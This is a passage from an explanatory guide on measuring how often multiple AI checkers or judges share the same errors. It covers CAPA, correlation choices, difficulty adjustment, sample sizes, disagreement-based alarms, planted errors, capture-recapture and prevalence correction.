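| Chance-adjusted agreement | 0.50 | Matching verdicts beyond what the error rates predict | The error rates themselves |
| Co-failure rate | 17.5% | How often every checker is wrong | How often a majority is wrong |

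For multiple-choice questions, a useful measure is how often two checkers choose the same answer when both are wrong. This rate is always 100% for yes-or-no verdicts, because only one wrong answer is possible.

Double fault is the share of items that both checkers get wrong. On false claims, it equals false agreement. Over all 1,000 claims it would be 5.5%, because A and B both approve 35 false claims and both reject 20 true ones. That lower figure mixes needless rejections with dangerous approvals, so it helps to report the false claims separately.

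Pairs of checkers with the same correlation can differ greatly in how often both accept a false claim. A and B have a correlation of 0.50 and jointly accept 17.5% of false claims. Two checkers that each accept only 2% of false claims would jointly accept about 1% at the same correlation. The checkers' error rates also limit how high their correlation can be, and for A and B the maximum is 0.88.

The tetrachoric correlation assumes that each verdict comes from a hidden tendency that follows a bell curve, and that the checker errs when the tendency passes some threshold. Confusing it with the Pearson correlation can cause large mistakes. Chen used the tetrachoric correlation, which averaged 0.78, to estimate that 67 models would all fail 2.1% of the mathematics problems. An earlier version of the analysis used the Pearson correlation of 0.53 and got 0.16%, which made the observed rate of 5.2%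 seem 32 times higher than predicted instead of about 2.5 times. Kohli notes that Kish's formula does need the Pearson correlation, so it would be a mistake to use the tetrachoric value of 0.74 for A and B.

With two checkers, the co-failure rate is the same as double fault. With three or more, the team has to count it directly, because it can't be calculated from pairwise figures.

### Chance-adjusted agreement and what it has found

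The best-developed measure of chance-adjusted agreement is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), introduced in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). It extends an older measure, error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance given their accuracies.

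Error consistency has two weaknesses on multiple-choice questions. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores the probabilities each model assigns to the options. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, their predictions are nearly identical, but they count as disagreeing.

CAPA uses the probabilities themselves. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. The agreement expected from independent models is

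c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × w

where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. For a question with k options, two wrong answers picked at random match with probability 1/(k − 1), and w is the average of that figure over the questions. Then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A CAPA value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means perfect agreement. When the probabilities are unavailable, the chosen answer is assigned a probability of 1 and the rest 0. For yes-or-no verdicts, CAPA then reduces to error consistency. A and B are both right or both wrong on 160 of the 200 false claims (80%), and independent models would be expected to match on 60%, so CAPA is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50.

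Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and this held after adjusting for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

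They also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes were. Plain error consistency also rose with accuracy. A measure of the distance between the models' probabilities showed no clear trend because it does not adjust for accuracy, so a team using it might have missed the problem.

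Later training may be part of the cause. A Falcon model and a Llama model of similar size had a CAPA of 0.04 before their developers trained them to follow instructions and 0.17 afterward. This is only one pair, but it suggests that a provenance record should cover later training as well as the base model.

CAPA assumes that when independent models answer wrongly, they are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. If models are much more likely to choose one wrong option than the others, two models that both choose it will look similar even if they have nothing else in common.

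### Separating hard claims from similar checkers

Two checkers can miss the same false claims simply because those claims are hard for any checker. To find out how much of the overlap this explains, the team can group the claims by difficulty and calculate the expected overlap within each group. Suppose 60 of the 200 false claims are hard and 140 are ordinary.

| Claims | A accepts | B accepts | Overlap if independent within the group |
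|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hard | 42 | 36 | 25.2 |
| 140 ordinary | 18 | 14 | 1.8 |
| All 200 | 60 | 50 | 27 |

Checkers A and B accepted 35 of the same false claims, 20 more than the 15 expected if their errors were independent. The difficulty of the claims accounts for 12 of those 20, and something else accounts for the other eight.

Kohli tested this by randomly shuffling each judge's errors within each of his three groups of items, sorted by how much people disagreed. The shuffling keeps the judge's error rate in each group but breaks any link with the other judges' errors. Over 10,000 shuffles, the correlation averaged 0.06 and never came near the 0.39 he observed, so human disagreement explained little of the overlap.

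Estimating difficulty from the models' own errors can lead to the opposite conclusion. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. They fitted a statistical model from educational testing that gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty, then measured the remaining correlation. Much of the apparent excess disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

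This could mean that the models were nearly independent once difficulty was taken into account. However, if every model in a study shares a misconception, the questions it affects will look difficult. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty programs of one type seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, but the correlation appeared when the researchers added other types, which disagreed with the first 40 on some people. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of shared errors, so the measured correlation depends on how difficulty is defined.

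A team can limit this problem by rating difficulty from something outside the panel, such as how obscure a fact is or how often people get it wrong. It should also report the unadjusted figure, because a false claim that both checkers accept does the same damage whatever led them to accept it. The adjusted figure helps the team choose a remedy. If difficulty explains nearly all of the overlap, another model will probably fail on the same claims, so the team needs a different kind of evidence.

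### How many claims are enough

Even a sample of 200 false claims gives only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for A and B's false agreement runs from about 13% to 23%, and for their correlation from about 0.37 to 0.64. If the model is right 80% of the time, finding 200 false claims requires labelling about 1,000 claims.

Detecting rare joint failures takes larger samples. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing none in 200 false claims would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that sees none therefore can't rule out a rate near 1.5%, which would let 150 of every 10,000 false claims through. When a test finds no joint failures, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of false claims tested, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Chen found that none of 130 multiple-choice questions was missed by all 52 models, but a slightly more cautious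 version of this calculation still gave an upper limit of 3%.

These calculations assume that the claims are independent. If 20 of the false claims come from one faulty document, they may be one mistake counted 20 times. The team can allow for this by resampling whole documents instead of single claims when it calculates the interval.

### What unlabelled claims can reveal

Labelling is expensive, but disagreements between checkers provide some information without it. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that when two experts disagree on a test, at least one of them has made a mistake, whereas two who agree completely could both be entirely right or entirely wrong.

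A and B disagree on 40 of the 200 false claims. Even without knowing that the claims are false, the team can conclude that the checkers made at least 40 errors between them, so at least one was wrong on 20 or more. If the team requires 95% accuracy, at least one checker has failed. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), also by Corrada-Emmanuel, turns this reasoning into an alarm that never goes off falsely but can miss failures. A and B actually made 110 errors on these claims, and comparing their verdicts doesn't reveal the 70 errors from the 35 claims that both accepted.

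Giving two checkers pairs of claims in which exactly one claim must be true can expose some of their shared errors. If both checkers accept both claims in a pair, they have both accepted a false one. Gorbett and colleagues call the proportion of pairs where this happens the consistency floor, because false agreement can't be lower. In their illustration with 100 pairs, the checkers share ten errors but only six show up as contradictions, so false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%.

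The floor can also give a minimum error rate among the claims that both checkers accept. If the checkers in the illustration accept at least one claim in common on 90 of the 100 pairs, then at least 6 of those 90 (6.7%) include a false claim that both accepted. The true figure is 10 of 90 (11.1%). Without labels or further assumptions, nobody can set an upper limit below 100%.

The floor captures much less of the false agreement among some checkers than among others. For models that tended to say yes, it captured 71% to 98%, depending on the collection, because they often accepted both claims in a pair. When Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold for a yes to remove this tendency, the floor captured only 30% to 78%. A low floor is therefore not reassuring, since the checkers may just be consistently wrong. A faulty pair in which both claims are true can also ruin the calculation, because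 the floor counts correctly accepting both as a shared error.

### Planting errors

The team can also insert errors itself and see which checkers find them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) did this with research manuscripts. In one example, the abstract's "2.25× speed-up" became 2.5×, which contradicted the results section. In another, the claim that the training and test data did not overlap became a claim that they were the same. Because several reviews can concern the same planted error, the study grouped its results by error instead of treating every review as a separate observation.

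The instructions must not reveal how many errors there are. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), giving GPT-5.4 the number of errors raised a score based on its error counts from 0.58 to 0.99, but a score for how well its findings overlapped with the real errors stayed at 0.20. The model reported a more accurate number of errors without getting better at finding them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overlap score rose from 0.28 to 0.51, but that also makes the test misleading, since nobody will know the number of errors in real use.

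Planted errors are easy to make, and the team knows where they are. However, they may not include the errors that matter most for independence, which are misconceptions that both checkers share and therefore accept as correct. A changed number, for example, is a slip that a careful reader can find. False claims that the model has actually made are a better test when the team has enough of them.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

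Capture-recapture appears to offer a way around labels. Ecologists use it to estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, describes the version for errors, which the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. If one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of these are the same, the total is about

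ab / c

If the second proofreader works independently and finds a fraction q of all the errors, they should also find the same fraction of the first proofreader's errors. So c/a estimates q, and dividing b by q gives the total.

The formula assumes that the checkers are independent, which is what the team is trying to measure. A rejects 140 of the 200 false claims, B rejects 150, and both reject 125. The formula gives 140 × 150 / 125 = 168 false claims in total. Since the checkers rejected 165 between them, the team would conclude that both checkers missed about three, when they actually missed 35.

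Of the 150 errors Song planted, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. These counts give an estimated total of about 102 errors, which implies that the two models together missed about 17, but they missed 65.

When checkers tend to miss the same errors, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. False alarms can make it too high if only one checker flags them. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that in ecology, misread genetic samples similarly inflate the estimate by creating "ghost" animals that are never caught again. The effects of shared misses and false alarms might cancel out, but the team can't know this without labels. If the checkers are positively correlated and false alarms have been removed, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum.

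### Adding, replacing or going outside

The labelled claims are most useful for comparing the available choices. Suppose the team tests a third checker, C, which accepts 70 of the 200 false claims and so looks worse than A or B.

| Checkers that must all accept a claim | False claims that get through, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| B | 50 |
| A and B | 35 |
| B and C | 20 |
| A, B and C | 15 |

C complements B better than A does, because it rejects 30 of the 50 false claims that B accepts. A rejects only five of the remaining 20. A also rejects 60 true claims that B accepts, so keeping it would create needless work. The team should probably replace A with C. It should also confirm C's results on fresh claims, because the best of several candidates may have come out ahead by luck.

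A new checker is worth adding if it rejects enough of the false claims that the current checkers all accept, without rejecting too many true ones. Its overall accuracy and its developer give only a rough indication of this. The gains from adding checkers also shrink quickly. In Kohli's panel, five judges had 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding four more raised this only to 2.18.

Before adding another model, the team should read the false claims that got past every checker. If the claims depend on facts such as treaty dates, the team needs documents that record those facts. If they contain faulty calculations, it can check them with a program. If some were mislabeled as false, the true rate of shared error is lower than it seemed. The team also needs an outside source when the measured risk is too high for the intended use. A 4.8% error rate among approved claims might be tolerable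 in a first draft, but not in the citations of a court filing.

A team that can't check every approved claim against an outside source can start with the claims the checkers accepted with the least confidence. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe had come to rejecting them. About 23% of the claims in the most doubtful tenth were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. A team without access to a model's internal activity would have to use a cruder measure of doubt, such as disagreement among repeated samples.

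The measurements go out of date when anything in the provenance record changes, such as the model version, the prompt or the search tool. Upgrading both checkers needs particular care because they may become more accurate but also make more similar mistakes. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the team can regularly rerun a small, private set of labelled claims. The set occasionally needs new claims because later models may no longer make the old mistakes.

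A change in the writer's accuracy matters even if the checkers stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction that can reveal such a change without new labels:

share of true claims = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

In the original test, A accepted 90% of the true claims, 30% of the false ones and 78% overall, so the estimated share of true claims is (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 80%. If A accepts 72% of claims the next month, the estimate falls to 70%. If the rates at which A and B both accept true claims and false claims stay the same, the share of false claims among those both approve would rise from 4.8% to about 7.9%.

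The correction needs a reasonably large labelled set. For a checker with A's rates that accepts 30% of the claims, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled examples, half of them true. The correction also works only while the checker's two acceptance rates stay the same. If the model starts making a new kind of mistake, the old rates no longer apply, and the team has to label claims again.
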